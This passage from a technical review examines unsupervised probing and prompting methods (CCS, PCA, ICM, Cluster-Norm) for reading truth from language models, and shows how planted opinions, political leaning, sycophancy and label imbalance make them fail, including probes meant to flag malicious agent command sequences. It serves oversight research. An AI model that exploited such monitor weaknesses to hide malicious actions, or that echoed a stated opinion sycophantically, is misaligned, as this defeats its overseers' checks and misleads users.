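A model could label a thousand statements by politicians "True" if they are liberal and "False" if they are conservative. After seeing the other 999 labels, it might give each label a probability of 0.95. If the labels instead followed its best guesses about which statements are true, it might give each one only 0.7, because truth is harder to judge from a single sentence than political leaning. With natural logarithms, mutual predictability would be about −51 for the political labels and −357 for the guesses about truth. At the usual setting of $\alpha = 50$, the political labels would score higher even if they contained 15,000 more logical contradictions.

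The word "True" in the prompt favors labels that track truth, but 999 examples of a different pattern can easily outweigh it. Canavan and colleagues, who used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM, found that most of the methods they tested followed the more salient feature even when the prompt named another.

### Coherence as compression

If neither negation nor predictability singles out truth, something else must explain why these methods did so well on benchmarks. Qiu and colleagues attribute this success to the pretrained model and give a theory that makes the idea precise.

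They imagine a model that answers a fixed list of questions $s_1, s_2, \dots$ in turn, with all its earlier answers in the prompt. The coherence of a set of answers $\pi$ is the log probability of getting exactly that set:

$$\chi(\pi) = \sum_n \log_2 P\big(\pi(s_n) \mid \pi(s_1), \dots, \pi(s_{n-1})\big)$$

In theory the order of the questions doesn't matter, because the probabilities multiply to give the joint probability of the whole set. Real language models satisfy this only approximately. An ideal code needs $-\log_2 P$ bits for a message of probability $P$, so $-\chi(\pi)$ is also the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model. The most coherent answers are therefore the ones the model can compress the most.

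Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with the sauces that people put on burgers and fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3, and four combinations of other sauces have 0.175 each. If each food is considered separately, mustard on the burger (0.35) is more probable than mayonnaise (0.3), but mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers.

ICM instead predicts each answer from all the others, including those later in the list, which can change which set of answers scores highest. If mayonnaise on both foods had a probability of only 0.01, it would no longer be a coherent choice. But anyone who had it on one food would still have it on the other, so each answer would be perfectly predictable from its partner, and the pair would still have the highest mutual predictability. Coherence depends on how likely the whole pattern was to begin with, which mutual predictability can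 miss. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two measures roughly agree when there are many loosely related questions, because the later answers then add little information to the earlier ones.

### The condition for success

The proof that coherence helps accuracy requires some correct labels. Let $N$ be the number of labelled questions, drawn at random from the list. The method then chooses the answers that do best on accuracy minus a penalty for incoherence:

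$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \left\{ \text{accuracy on the labels} - \sqrt{\frac{-2\chi(\pi) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}} \right\}$$

Here $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If $\pi^*$ is the set of correct answers, then with probability $1-\delta$ the accuracy over the whole list is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2G + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad G = -2\chi(\pi^*) + \log_2 e$$

The guarantee is strong when $G$ is small compared with $N$, which means that the correct answers are already easy for the model to predict and there are enough labels.

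The guarantee can be weak even when the model predicts the correct answers well. Suppose there are 1,000 questions and the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each correct answer given the earlier ones. The correct answers then take 152 bits to encode. With 1,000 random labels and $\delta = 0.05$, the guaranteed accuracy is only 21%. Because some questions would be labelled more than once, those labels would cover about 63% of the questions, so copying them would give higher accuracy than the theorem guarantees. If the probability were 0.99, the guarantee would rise to 74%. The theorem is more useful for showing what accuracy depends on than for predicting how high it will be.

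In another theorem, they show that a lower bound on accuracy is highest when the model's distribution over answers is as close as possible to the distribution that generated the data. (The published bound seems to have the wrong sign on one term, but this doesn't affect which model maximizes it.) The result applies only when $\delta$ is extremely small, far below $2^{-152}$ in the example above. Qiu and colleagues present it as a reason to use a pretrained model and do not claim that coherence beats other ways of preventing overfitting.

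None of this directly covers ICM or bootstrapping, which have no labelled questions, and with $N = 0$ there is no guarantee. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the pretraining text can take the place of the labels. Maximising coherence alone would then be equivalent to balancing coherence against accuracy, given the right number of new questions. Their argument assumes that training loss is roughly proportional to the number of errors and that certain averages converge as the number of questions grows. They acknowledge that they prove neither assumption in general.

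### When a human error is coherent

If the pretraining text serves as the labels, then "accuracy" means agreement with that text. $\pi^*$ is the set of answers that the labels come from, and the proofs don't require those answers to be true. The proofs would be the same if $\pi^*$ were the set of answers that most people believe.

A model trained only on European astronomy from before Copernicus could be asked whether the Sun circles the Earth, whether the Earth stands still and whether the stars turn around it each day. Answering "Yes" to all three would be consistent and would match nearly everything in the model's training text. Even if the model approximated its source very well, the correct answers would still take many bits to write down. The condition for success therefore fails, and searching for more coherent answers would make the model more consistently wrong.

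Qiu and colleagues consider a version of this objection, in which coherence optimisation settles on a conspiracy theory. They reply that the model's knowledge makes most such theories incoherent, because they clash with so much else in the training text. This is a good reply for fringe beliefs and isolated mistakes, and one of their experiments supports it. They had GPT-5 write both honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to difficult maths problems, and used a very small model as the judge. The judge gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one at a time, but the honest ones scored higher on a measure of how well the solutions to about five related problems fitted together. However, GPT-5 made up these errors on request rather than drawing them from a shared false theory, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the errors support one another.

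For the general case, Qiu and colleagues state a weaker requirement, that the true answers be more coherent than the average set of answers drawn from the model. They do not prove that this is sufficient, and it cannot be, because the method searches for the most coherent set, and a set can be more coherent than average without being the most coherent.

Ten yes/no questions, with 1,024 possible sets of answers, are enough for a counterexample:

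| Set of answers | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The popular error | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| The truth | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Each of the other 1,022 | about 0.0006 | 10.7 |
| Average draw from the model | – | 7.3 |

The truth meets the requirement, since it takes less than half as many bits as the average draw, but the most coherent set is still the popular error. To guarantee the right result, the truth would have to be more coherent than every other set.

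Asking more questions on the same subject could favour the popular error over the truth. Suppose a well-chosen prompt makes an accurate speaker 1,000 times more probable, according to the model, than one who shares the popular error. This gives the true answers an advantage of about 10 bits, which does not grow with the number of questions. If the model predicts each popular answer with a probability of 0.95 and its best guess at each true answer with 0.7, the popular answers gain 0.44 bits per question. In an idealised model that infers who is speaking and then predicts the answers, the popular answers would become more probable overall after 23 questions. The gap between 0.95 and 0.7 is invented, but a gap in that direction is plausible for hard questions, where the training data contain plenty of human opinion and little reliable evidence.

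The experiments by Qiu and colleagues also suggest that answers can become more coherent without becoming better. When they tried to raise coherence on school maths problems, some early runs collapsed, which they attribute to the search settling on answers with high coherence and low accuracy. They stabilised the search by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original predictions. In another experiment, they had Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly revise its answers to twelve scientific and four emotional questions, each in light of the others. The scientific answers drifted towards the emotional style, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". The researchers call this example lightly cherry-picked, and it concerns style rather than truth, but the style that spread suited only a quarter of the questions.

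Qiu and colleagues argue more hopefully from history that ideologies people now recognise as wrong, such as the moral defence of slavery, usually turned out to be incoherent with another belief, in this case the idea of universal human rights. But incoherence shows only that one of the beliefs must be dropped. A search that minimises bits would drop whichever belief leaves the lower total when removed, and in a text written mostly by defenders of slavery, that could be the idea of universal rights. Qiu and colleagues also describe the correction as coming from new observations, which a model doesn't receive when it rearranges its answers to a fixed list of questions.

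## Experiments in which another feature competes with truth

The theorems about CCS don't establish whether training would ever produce a probe that tracks something other than truth. Several groups have tested this with data in which another feature varies independently of the correct answers. If that feature matches the correct answers on half of the examples, a technique that tracks it will be right about half of the time. Comparing the technique's outputs with the labels for truth and for the other feature shows which one it tracks.

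### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues used three of the datasets from the original CCS experiments. The task in IMDb is to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, in BoolQ to answer yes/no questions about a passage, and in DBpedia to identify the topic of a short text. Their models were T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions), and Chinchilla-70B. Besides CCS and PCA, they tried k-means, which sorts the differences between contrast-pair activations into two groups of nearby points. They ran each method from 50 random starting points and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the CCS run with the lowest loss.

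In the simplest experiment, half of the film-review prompts ended with the added word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". All the unsupervised methods had classified the reviews well from Chinchilla's activations before these words were added, but accuracy then fell to about 50%. PCA and k-means now sorted the prompts by the added word. A substantial share of the CCS runs did so perfectly while others did not, even though the runs differed only in their random starting weights.

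These words were unusually easy to detect because the researchers read the activations at the last word of each text, which was the added word. Even so, the effect depended on the dataset and the model. On DBpedia, PCA and k-means still found the right topics in Chinchilla's activations, while CCS found the topic in some runs and the added word in others. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected, which the researchers attributed to its training on instructions.

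A supervised probe did well in these experiments, which suggests that the activations still contained the correct answers. However, Farquhar and colleagues measured its accuracy on its own training examples, where a probe with thousands of weights can score well by memorising. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) repeated the random-word experiment with separate training and test examples and a different model, Mistral-7B. The supervised probe reached 94% accuracy and CCS reached 53%, so the activations did contain the correct answers, but CCS failed to find them.

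Real datasets often contain people's opinions, though they rarely have a stray "Banana" at the end of each text. In the next experiment, Farquhar and colleagues introduced a character called Alice, an expert on film reviews. After each review they inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, and they ended the prompt with "What do you think? I think it is". The unsupervised methods learned to predict Alice's opinion and did little better than guessing at predicting whether the review itself was positive. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL needed several, and the researchers used five in their main comparison.

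The prompt made agreement with Alice predictable, because it also stated that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. A simpler possible explanation, which Farquhar and colleagues point out, is that the probes may have detected only whether the text contained the same word twice, as in "Alice thinks it is positive" followed by "I think it is positive". Such a probe would match Alice's opinion perfectly even if the model did not represent anybody's beliefs.

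They avoided this shortcut by leaving Alice's opinion on the test example unstated. The prompt showed Alice classifying several texts by topic. She answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and the prompt explained that she dislikes capitalism and avoids the word "company". Half of the test texts were about companies. With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on those texts but did well on the rest, so testing them only on other topics would not have revealed the problem. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right topic on both kinds of text.

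This result is weaker than the others. The test sentence began with "Alice says", so a text that gave Alice's usual wrong answer was, in a sense, the true one. Laurito and colleagues also failed to reproduce the effect on three smaller models. With Mistral-7B, none of their CCS probes adopted Alice's view of companies. They suspect the difference is due to model size, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters, but no one appears to have tested this directly.

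### Instructions that should not matter

Farquhar and colleagues also ran an experiment without a planted feature. They asked Chinchilla about answers from TruthfulQA, with or without an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. In a third version, they addressed the instruction to a "Professor Smith". Accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and better with either form of the instruction, especially for PCA and k-means. The T5 models did not clearly show this pattern.

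Laurito and colleagues considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous and found that their results on the dataset varied too much to interpret. They got a clearer result on CommonClaim, a collection of true and false statements that includes many common misconceptions. The table gives accuracy in per cent with Mistral-7B.

| Prompt | PCA | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66 | 66 | 81 |
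| Literal instruction | 79 | 73 | 81 |
| Literal instruction to Professor Smith | 79 | 76 | 81 |

The supervised probe did equally well with all three prompts, so the activations seem to have held about the same amount of usable information about truth each time. The instruction made that information easier to find without labels. However, a developer with no labels cannot compare the three accuracies to find out which prompt works best.

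### A professor's answer to a maths problem

Canavan and colleagues extended these tests in 2026 to few-shot prompting, easy-to-hard probes, ensembles and hybrids, using Llama 3.1 8B. Each GSM8K prompt contained a problem and two solutions, one correct and one incorrect, followed by the claim that Response 1 was more correct than Response 2. The researchers then added a feature that pointed to one of the two solutions at random. They tried three such features, one at a time:

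| Added feature | Change to the prompt | Effect on accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Stated opinion | "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the result of one solution | falls by more than 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops in one solution | stays within 5 points |
| Tense | one solution rewritten in the past or future tense | stays within 2 points |

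They call the professor's answer a test of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a view that someone has expressed.

An average fall of ten points can hide a much larger effect. Suppose a technique is right on 80% of the ordinary problems. If the professor's support raised that to 95% when he was right, and his opposition cut it to 45% when he was wrong, the overall accuracy would be 70%. The technique would then be worse than guessing on exactly the problems where someone needs it to disagree with the professor. (These figures are invented, but the random choice of solution means that gains on one half of the problems always offset losses on the other.)

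The professor also differs from the punctuation in an important respect, which is that his opinion would normally be evidence. Imagine a reader who is 70% sure of one solution and then learns that a professor, who is right nine times in ten, prefers the other. By Bayes' rule, the reader should now be 79% sure of the other solution:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.79$$

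Llama had to judge the solutions without first working through them, so it was probably uncertain about many of them. Some of the loss may therefore come from reasonably relying on the professor, who happened to know nothing in this dataset. Without labels, neither the model nor the technique could detect that he was unreliable.

This makes the result less of a mistake, but no safer for a developer. When the experts are wrong, a technique that gives weight to their opinion will repeat their error, although it was supposed to provide an independent check. The small effects of punctuation and tense are encouraging by comparison, because they suggest that the techniques can ignore at least some formatting. But "Banana" and "Shed" show that a technique can also end up detecting an irrelevant feature entirely instead of truth.

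### How Cluster-Norm is meant to help

"Banana" appears in both halves of a contrast pair, so it ought to cancel out when a probe compares them. Laurito and colleagues offer an explanation of why it doesn't. A model may represent combinations of features as well as the features themselves, and earlier work had found signs of this. Suppose that one number in the activations is 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. Suppose that another number is 1 if the text describes the review correctly and −1 if it does not. Four reviews would then give these values:

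| Review | Added word | Combination: "positive" text | Combination: "negative" text | Truth: "positive" text | Truth: "negative" text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Banana | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Bad | Banana | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Good | Shed | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Bad | Shed | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Both numbers take opposite values on the two halves of every pair, so a probe could satisfy the CCS loss with either. Ordinary normalisation changes nothing here, because it subtracts each column's average and every average is already zero. The theorems allow features like the combination number, but a model might never have computed one. The random-word experiments suggest that models do compute something like it.

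Cluster-Norm normalises the activations separately within groups of similar prompts:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair. Anything that takes opposite values on the two halves cancels out, while anything they share, such as the added word, remains.
2. Sort these averages into groups with a clustering algorithm. Laurito and colleagues used HDBSCAN, which decides for itself how many groups there are.
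3. Within each group, take the activations of the "positive" texts, subtract their mean and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "negative" texts.
4. Train CCS or a PCA probe on the results.

If the groups are "Banana" and "Shed", subtracting each group's mean reduces the combination number to 0. For example, the number is 1 for every "positive" text in the "Banana" group, so the mean is also 1, and the other columns cancel in the same way. The subtraction doesn't change the truth number, whose mean is still zero because each group contains good and bad reviews. The researchers normalised the test examples in the ordinary way because they wanted a probe that would work on data outside the original groups.

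With Mistral-7B, the results in per cent were:

| Added feature | Probe | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster-Norm | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Cluster-Norm recovered more than half of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases and almost none in the last. It usually helped on the five other models Laurito and colleagues tried, though less with Alice's opinion than with random words, and it did worse than ordinary normalisation on one small model, Phi-2. Alice's opinion also reduced accuracy less in their experiments than in those of Farquhar and colleagues, so there was less to recover. The method did not reduce the effect of the instructions on CommonClaim, and Laurito and colleagues do not claim that it can separate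 what a model knows from what a simulated character believes.

The table of four reviews shows a weakness in the method. Both halves of a pair also share whether the review is good or bad, so this information too remains after the averaging in step 1. If the algorithm grouped the prompts by sentiment, every "positive" text in the group of good reviews would be correct. Subtracting the mean would then erase the truth number and keep the combination number. The method works only if the unwanted feature forms clearer groups than the property that determines the right answer. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge a form of this problem. They assume that the averages contain no information about knowledge, and report that this seems to hold in practice.

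Cluster-Norm did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA when Canavan and colleagues applied it to the GSM8K problems with a professor's answer. They don't say why, but the professor's opinion may have been harder to cluster than Alice's. Her opinion came in only two forms, "positive" and "negative", which a clustering algorithm can easily tell apart. The professor gave a different number for each problem, and the model could tell which solution he favoured only by comparing that number with both results. Prompts in which he favoured Response 1 may therefore not have formed a group. This was a single dataset and model, so the result doesn't show that the method never works, but opinions in real data are more likely to resemble the professor's than Alice's.

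### Political statements and news comments

Researchers added all of these features. Canavan and colleagues also used two datasets whose text already contained the competing features.

LIAR contains political statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. Each has one label for whether it is factually correct and another for whether it leans left or right, and in this dataset the two labels are uncorrelated. The researchers gave the model the same statements with two different claims to judge:

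- "The given statement is politically left-wing."
- "The given political statement is factually correct."

Every method agreed more closely with the political labels than with the factual ones when the prompt asked about politics, as it should. But every method except the ensembles of PCA probes also did this when the prompt asked about facts.

Anyone using such a technique for fact-checking would get scores that look like judgements of accuracy but mostly sort the statements by party. Since party and truth are uncorrelated here, the scores would be little help in identifying which statements are true. The problem could be harder to notice if one party's statements were more accurate, because sorting by party would then do better than chance.

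The experiment cannot fully separate two possible causes. Political leaning may have crowded out a factual judgement that the model was able to make, or the model may have known too little to judge the claims. Many claims that fact-checkers examine depend on a specific vote, date or statistic, which a model with 8 billion parameters that answers immediately may not know. If the model lacked the knowledge, the technique still failed, but a better search through the activations would not fix it.

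Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news sites, avoids most of this difficulty. It has labels for toxicity and sexual explicitness, and a reader can judge both from the comment alone. The claims were "This comment is toxic" and "This comment is sexually explicit". The techniques did well when the prompt was about toxicity. When it was about explicitness, the answers from all of them except bootstrapped few-shot prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

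The two features overlap in everyday comments because explicit remarks are often insults, so some agreement with both sets of labels could be unavoidable. But this overlap doesn't explain why agreement with the wrong labels was as high as with the right ones. The prompt included the words "sexually explicit", which Llama can presumably interpret.

Bootstrapping may have done better because the model's first answers already tracked explicitness slightly more than toxicity, and later rounds amplified the difference. On LIAR, weak first answers about facts could have given way to a political pattern that was easier to continue. This is a guess, as Canavan and colleagues don't explain why the technique produced answers that fit the prompt on one dataset but not on the other.

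The easy-to-hard probe learned its direction only from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, yet its scores on LIAR matched political leaning better than factual correctness. Prominent political content in the probe's training data can't explain this, since there was none. The direction it learned from number comparisons must already have overlapped with political leaning, at least slightly.

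### Truth and politics in models trained on facts

Earlier work makes such an overlap more plausible. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, and then had them score political opinions. The training data came from four sources:

- TruthfulQA, with its popular misconceptions;
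- FEVER, which consists of claims based on Wikipedia;
- SciQ, a set of science questions;
- 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods that the researchers generated with GPT-4 and Gemini.

For each source, they trained Pythia models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on five splits of the data. The political test set contained 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic, written by GPT-3.5 Turbo to be similar in style and length.

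The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the gap usually grew with model size. Among the models trained on facts, the gap in favour of left-leaning statements was largest on labour unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on the death penalty and taxation.

The researchers checked whether political content in the datasets could be the cause. A keyword search found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and they removed it before training. They also trained a very simple model that relies on three-word sequences, to see whether true statements and left-leaning ones merely shared phrasing. That model showed a similar pattern on the generated facts but not on the other three datasets, and the cause remains unexplained.

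Part of the gap may not be an error. Some political opinions contain factual claims, on climate change for example, and the better-supported side ought to score higher on those. A language model wrote all the statements, and it may have written one side's more persuasively. Fulay and colleagues did not test whether a statement's politics led their models to misjudge its factual accuracy.

The study suggests that political leaning and truth may not be separate features inside a model, even if researchers choose examples in which the two labels are unrelated. The reward models were trained on correctly labeled facts, almost none of them political, and still came to score political opinions differently. If what a probe detects as "true" already includes a political component, a dataset like LIAR will expose it, even if politics is not the most prominent feature in the data.

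### A preference for poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on pairs of poems written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, keeping only pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun". The correct answer was always the poem with that word, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM with Llama 70B did no better than guessing.

The researchers conclude that ICM can bring out only concepts that are "salient" to the model. They must mean that the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun, since the word "sun" is easy to detect in a poem. This failure differs from the one on LIAR, where the prompt named the right feature but the techniques followed another.

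A labelling based on the word "sun" would probably score very well on mutual predictability, because a model that sees a hundred such labels could easily guess the next. ICM still didn't find this labelling, probably because its search builds on the model's own predictions and so tends to end up near the model's initial reading of the question.

Wen and colleagues also argue that mutual predictability overcomes the problem Farquhar and colleagues found with CCS, that prominent features other than truth satisfy the same logical conditions. The experiments by Wen and colleagues don't test this claim, because none of them sets a planted opinion or a political leaning against the truth. Canavan and colleagues ran such tests, but with bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM. The failure of bootstrapping on LIAR is therefore only indirect evidence against ICM.

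### Whether anyone has measured salience

Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that salience explains most of these failures. They suggest that a professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense, political leaning more than factual correctness, and toxicity more than sexual explicitness. They base this hypothesis on the same results it is meant to explain, so by itself it is circular. For example, political leaning counts as more salient than factual correctness only because the techniques found it.

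Two observations still give the idea some support. Zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts and several kinds of probe all leaned towards the same feature on LIAR, which a quirk in the training of one of them would not explain. Comparing two prompts on the same statements also shows that the preference runs in one direction. However, neither observation would let a researcher predict which feature prompts and probes will lean towards on a new dataset.

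A definition that doesn't depend on the outcome does exist. For Laurito and colleagues, a feature is salient if the data vary a lot along its direction. The relevant data here are the differences between the two halves of each contrast pair. Let $X$ be the position of the normalised "positive" activation along some direction, and $Y$ that of the "negative" one. Both average zero after normalisation, so:

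$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY]$$

The first two terms are large when the activations lie far from zero, which resembles the confidence favored by CCS. The last term increases the total when the two halves have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. If every pair has the values 1 and −1, in either order, the variance is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If the halves of each pair are instead both 1 or both −1, it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. These similarities help explain why CCS and PCA gave the same answers in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would have.

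The match is only approximate because CCS can give a small difference a large weight, so a feature with low variance can also reach a low loss. Variance probably matters because training starts with small weights and makes faster progress on large differences.

By this definition, PCA always finds the most salient feature, because its probe is the direction of greatest variance. For other methods, the claim that the probe finds the most salient feature can be tested, and the evidence is mixed. In Chinchilla's DBpedia activations, the direction of greatest variance followed the correct choice, and the direction of second-greatest variance followed the added word, "Banana" or "Shed". K-means found the correct choice, as predicted, but CCS sometimes found the added word. In the experiment with Alice's dislike of companies, the direction of greatest variance in Mistral's activations also followed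 the correct choice, and CCS probes never followed Alice's view.

That experiment also shows that the definition cannot cover prompting. Using the same biased prompts, Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral directly for the topic that Alice would name. On company texts, Mistral's agreement with the correct topic fell from 96% to 39%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 97% to 17%. Alice's view therefore strongly affected Mistral's next-word predictions but barely affected the unsupervised probes on its activations. A feature can evidently be prominent in a model's output without being prominent in the activations that a probe reads, so there may be no single ranking of features by salience.

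The ranking also depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Farquhar et al. and Laurito et al. divided each number in the activations by its standard deviation, while Canavan et al. subtracted only the mean. If one number varies between −6 and 6 with a speaker's politics, and another varies between −2 and 2 with truth, the first has nine times the variance. Dividing each by its standard deviation would make the variances equal, so a PCA probe would no longer favour politics, even though the model is unchanged.

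Relevance, rather than salience, could explain the GSM8K results. The professor's answer is more relevant to the question than altered punctuation is, and it may also be more salient. To separate the two explanations, researchers could plant an opinion from someone the prompt describes as always guessing. If that opinion had the same effect as the professor's, salience would be the better explanation. If the effect vanished, the model was probably treating the professor's answer as evidence.

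Researchers could test the salience hypothesis directly by measuring how much of the variation in the activations each feature accounts for before running any technique, then checking whether the ranking predicts which feature the technique finds. Canavan and colleagues did not do this for LIAR or Civil Comments, although both datasets have the necessary labels. A developer without labels for truth could measure only the competing features they had already thought of.

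## Experiments that vary the share of correct examples

In the experiments with rival features, techniques often missed the truth because another feature was easier to find. A technique can also miss the truth when almost every training example is correct, because the data then contain very little that distinguishes true claims from false ones.

Anyone who searches for rare failures will have data like this. For example, nearly all the commands that a company's AI agents run should be harmless. If one command sequence in a thousand is malicious, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. The developer cannot fix this by picking equal numbers of harmless and malicious sequences, because that would require the missing labels.

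Angsten and Hays (2023) pointed out in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* that the balanced benchmarks used by Burns and colleagues did not test the effect of label imbalance.

### How normalisation can remove the truth

Subtracting separate averages from the "True" and "False" texts preserves the difference between correct and incorrect texts on balanced data, because half of the texts in each group are correct. But if every claim in the training set is correct, every text that ends in "True" is correct and every text that ends in "False" is incorrect. Subtracting the averages then removes the difference between correct and incorrect texts along with the difference between the last words.

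A one-dimensional illustration shows what happens between these extremes. Suppose that one number in the activations is +1 when a text is correct and −1 when it is not, and that a share $p$ of the claims is correct. Over the "True" texts, this number averages $2p-1$. Subtracting that average leaves $2(1-p)$ for a correct claim and $-2p$ for an incorrect one, so the variance is:

$$p\,[2(1-p)]^2 + (1-p)\,[2p]^2 = 4p(1-p)$$

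| Share correct | Value for a correct claim | Value for an incorrect claim | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 |

The "False" texts have the same values with the signs reversed.

A PCA probe takes the direction of greatest variance, so it can miss truth when most claims are correct and truth varies little. If another feature had a variance of 0.25 whatever the share of correct claims, truth would have four times that variance on balanced data, and PCA would find truth. Once more than about 93% of the claims were correct, PCA would find the other feature instead.

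CCS does not choose a direction by its variance, but it needs larger weights as the share of correct claims approaches 100%. To give the "True" version of a correct claim a probability of 0.9, the probe needs a weight of about 2.2 on this number when the data are balanced and about 110 when 99% of the claims are correct. The constant $b$ cannot replace the larger weight because it moves both probabilities in a pair in the same direction. At 100%, the number is zero for every text, so no weight is large enough.

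In a blog post about their study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues add that a classifier with a convex loss could not learn to do better than chance in this extreme case. This is because both groups of texts now have the same average activation, so a linear probe gives them the same average score. With a convex loss, spreading the scores around that average can only raise the average loss, so the probe does best by giving every text the same score, even if it has the correct labels. The usual loss for supervised probes is convex, so a supervised probe is not a meaningful ceiling when all the training examples are of one kind. The argument does not apply to CCS, whose loss is not convex.

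All of this concerns which direction the probe learns. Once the direction is fixed, subtracting the averages shifts all the truth scores equally. This doesn't affect the AUROC, but it can make zero a bad dividing line between correct and incorrect claims. With 99% correct claims, the truth scores in the illustration would be 0.04 for correct claims and −3.96 for incorrect ones. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 would put about 48% of the correct claims below zero, even though the AUROC would still be above 0.99.

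Prompting does not involve this normalisation, but the methods that generate labels for prompts have a related problem. Wen and colleagues gave ICM consistency rules to stop it from labelling every example the same way, but uniform labels are correct for a set of commands that are all safe. The rule for maths problems would not always prevent uniform labels either, because two different answers can both be false. Even when uniform labels are correct, a prompt built from them contains no example of the failure that the developer is looking for.

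### A lopsided result on maths solutions

Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. They used the smaller Llama model and measured how well each technique ranked correct test solutions above incorrect ones. The zero-shot prompt, the random probe and the easy-to-hard probe do not use this training set, so their results do not change.

When every training solution was correct, CCS and PCA probes did significantly worse than on balanced data, as expected from the normalisation argument. When every training solution was incorrect, they did about as well as on balanced data, or better. By the same argument, they should have done just as badly as in the all-correct case, because swapping $p$ and $1-p$ leaves $4p(1-p)$ unchanged. Canavan and colleagues call the result surprising and do not explain it.

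One possible explanation is that the illustration treats all incorrect solutions alike. A model may represent a glaring error as more false than a subtle one, but may represent correct solutions to a school maths problem as about equally true. Suppose the number for truth were −1.8 for half of the incorrect solutions and −0.2 for the other half, but 1.1 and 0.9 for the two halves of the correct ones. The variance would then be 0.64 in a set of incorrect solutions and 0.01 in a set of correct ones. A probe could learn the direction of truth from the difference between glaring and subtle errors, even if its training data contained no correct solutions.

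This explanation is a guess, and it does not account for why some probes did better without any correct solutions, because the variance would be even higher on balanced data, at about 1.3. Researchers could test the rest of the explanation by training a supervised probe on balanced data and measuring the variance of correct and incorrect solutions separately along the probe's direction.

The explanation matters because a developer can choose how to word a claim. Replacing "this solution is correct" with "this solution contains an error" turns a training set of mostly true claims into one of mostly false claims. This rewording would be an easy remedy if probes perform better because the right answer is usually "False", but it would not help if they perform better because incorrect solutions vary more. The GSM8K experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because there the right answer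 is "False" exactly when the solution is incorrect.

### Safe and malicious command sequences

The other experiment is closer to a real search for rare failures. It uses Ctrl-Z, a dataset of 3,438 sequences of ten computer commands. Each sequence is labelled safe or malicious, and about two thirds are safe. The sequences come from 157 tasks, and no task appears in both the training and test data. Canavan and colleagues made training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe and tested both Llama models. The aim was to rank safe test sequences above malicious ones.

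With 99% or 100% safe training data, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the larger model. Its AUROC with the smaller model was only 0.67. CCS reached 0.75 with that model on balanced data, so a better result was possible.

Imbalance in the hard set cannot affect the easy-to-hard probe, but the probe works only if what it learns from number comparisons also applies to commands. The two scores show how uncertain this is.

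The comparison also slightly favors CCS and PCA over this probe, because only they used test labels to choose which end of the direction means "true". The probe's 0.87 is therefore closer to what a developer could obtain than the 0.75 for CCS is.

Imbalance is not the only reason for the low scores. According to the blog post, the unsupervised techniques already did poorly when half of the sequences were safe, and often got worse with less balanced data. The techniques also had few malicious sequences to learn from in the 99% set, which would have had fewer than 20 even if it contained every available safe training sequence.

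The results also count against rewording the question as a remedy. The researchers asked whether each sequence was suspicious, so every right answer in a training set of only safe sequences was "No". Every right answer was also negative in the GSM8K set with only incorrect solutions. The probes did well in that maths experiment but poorly here, which suggests that negative answers are not enough to make them work. This evidence is weak because the two tasks differ in many other ways.

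### What else separates the sequences

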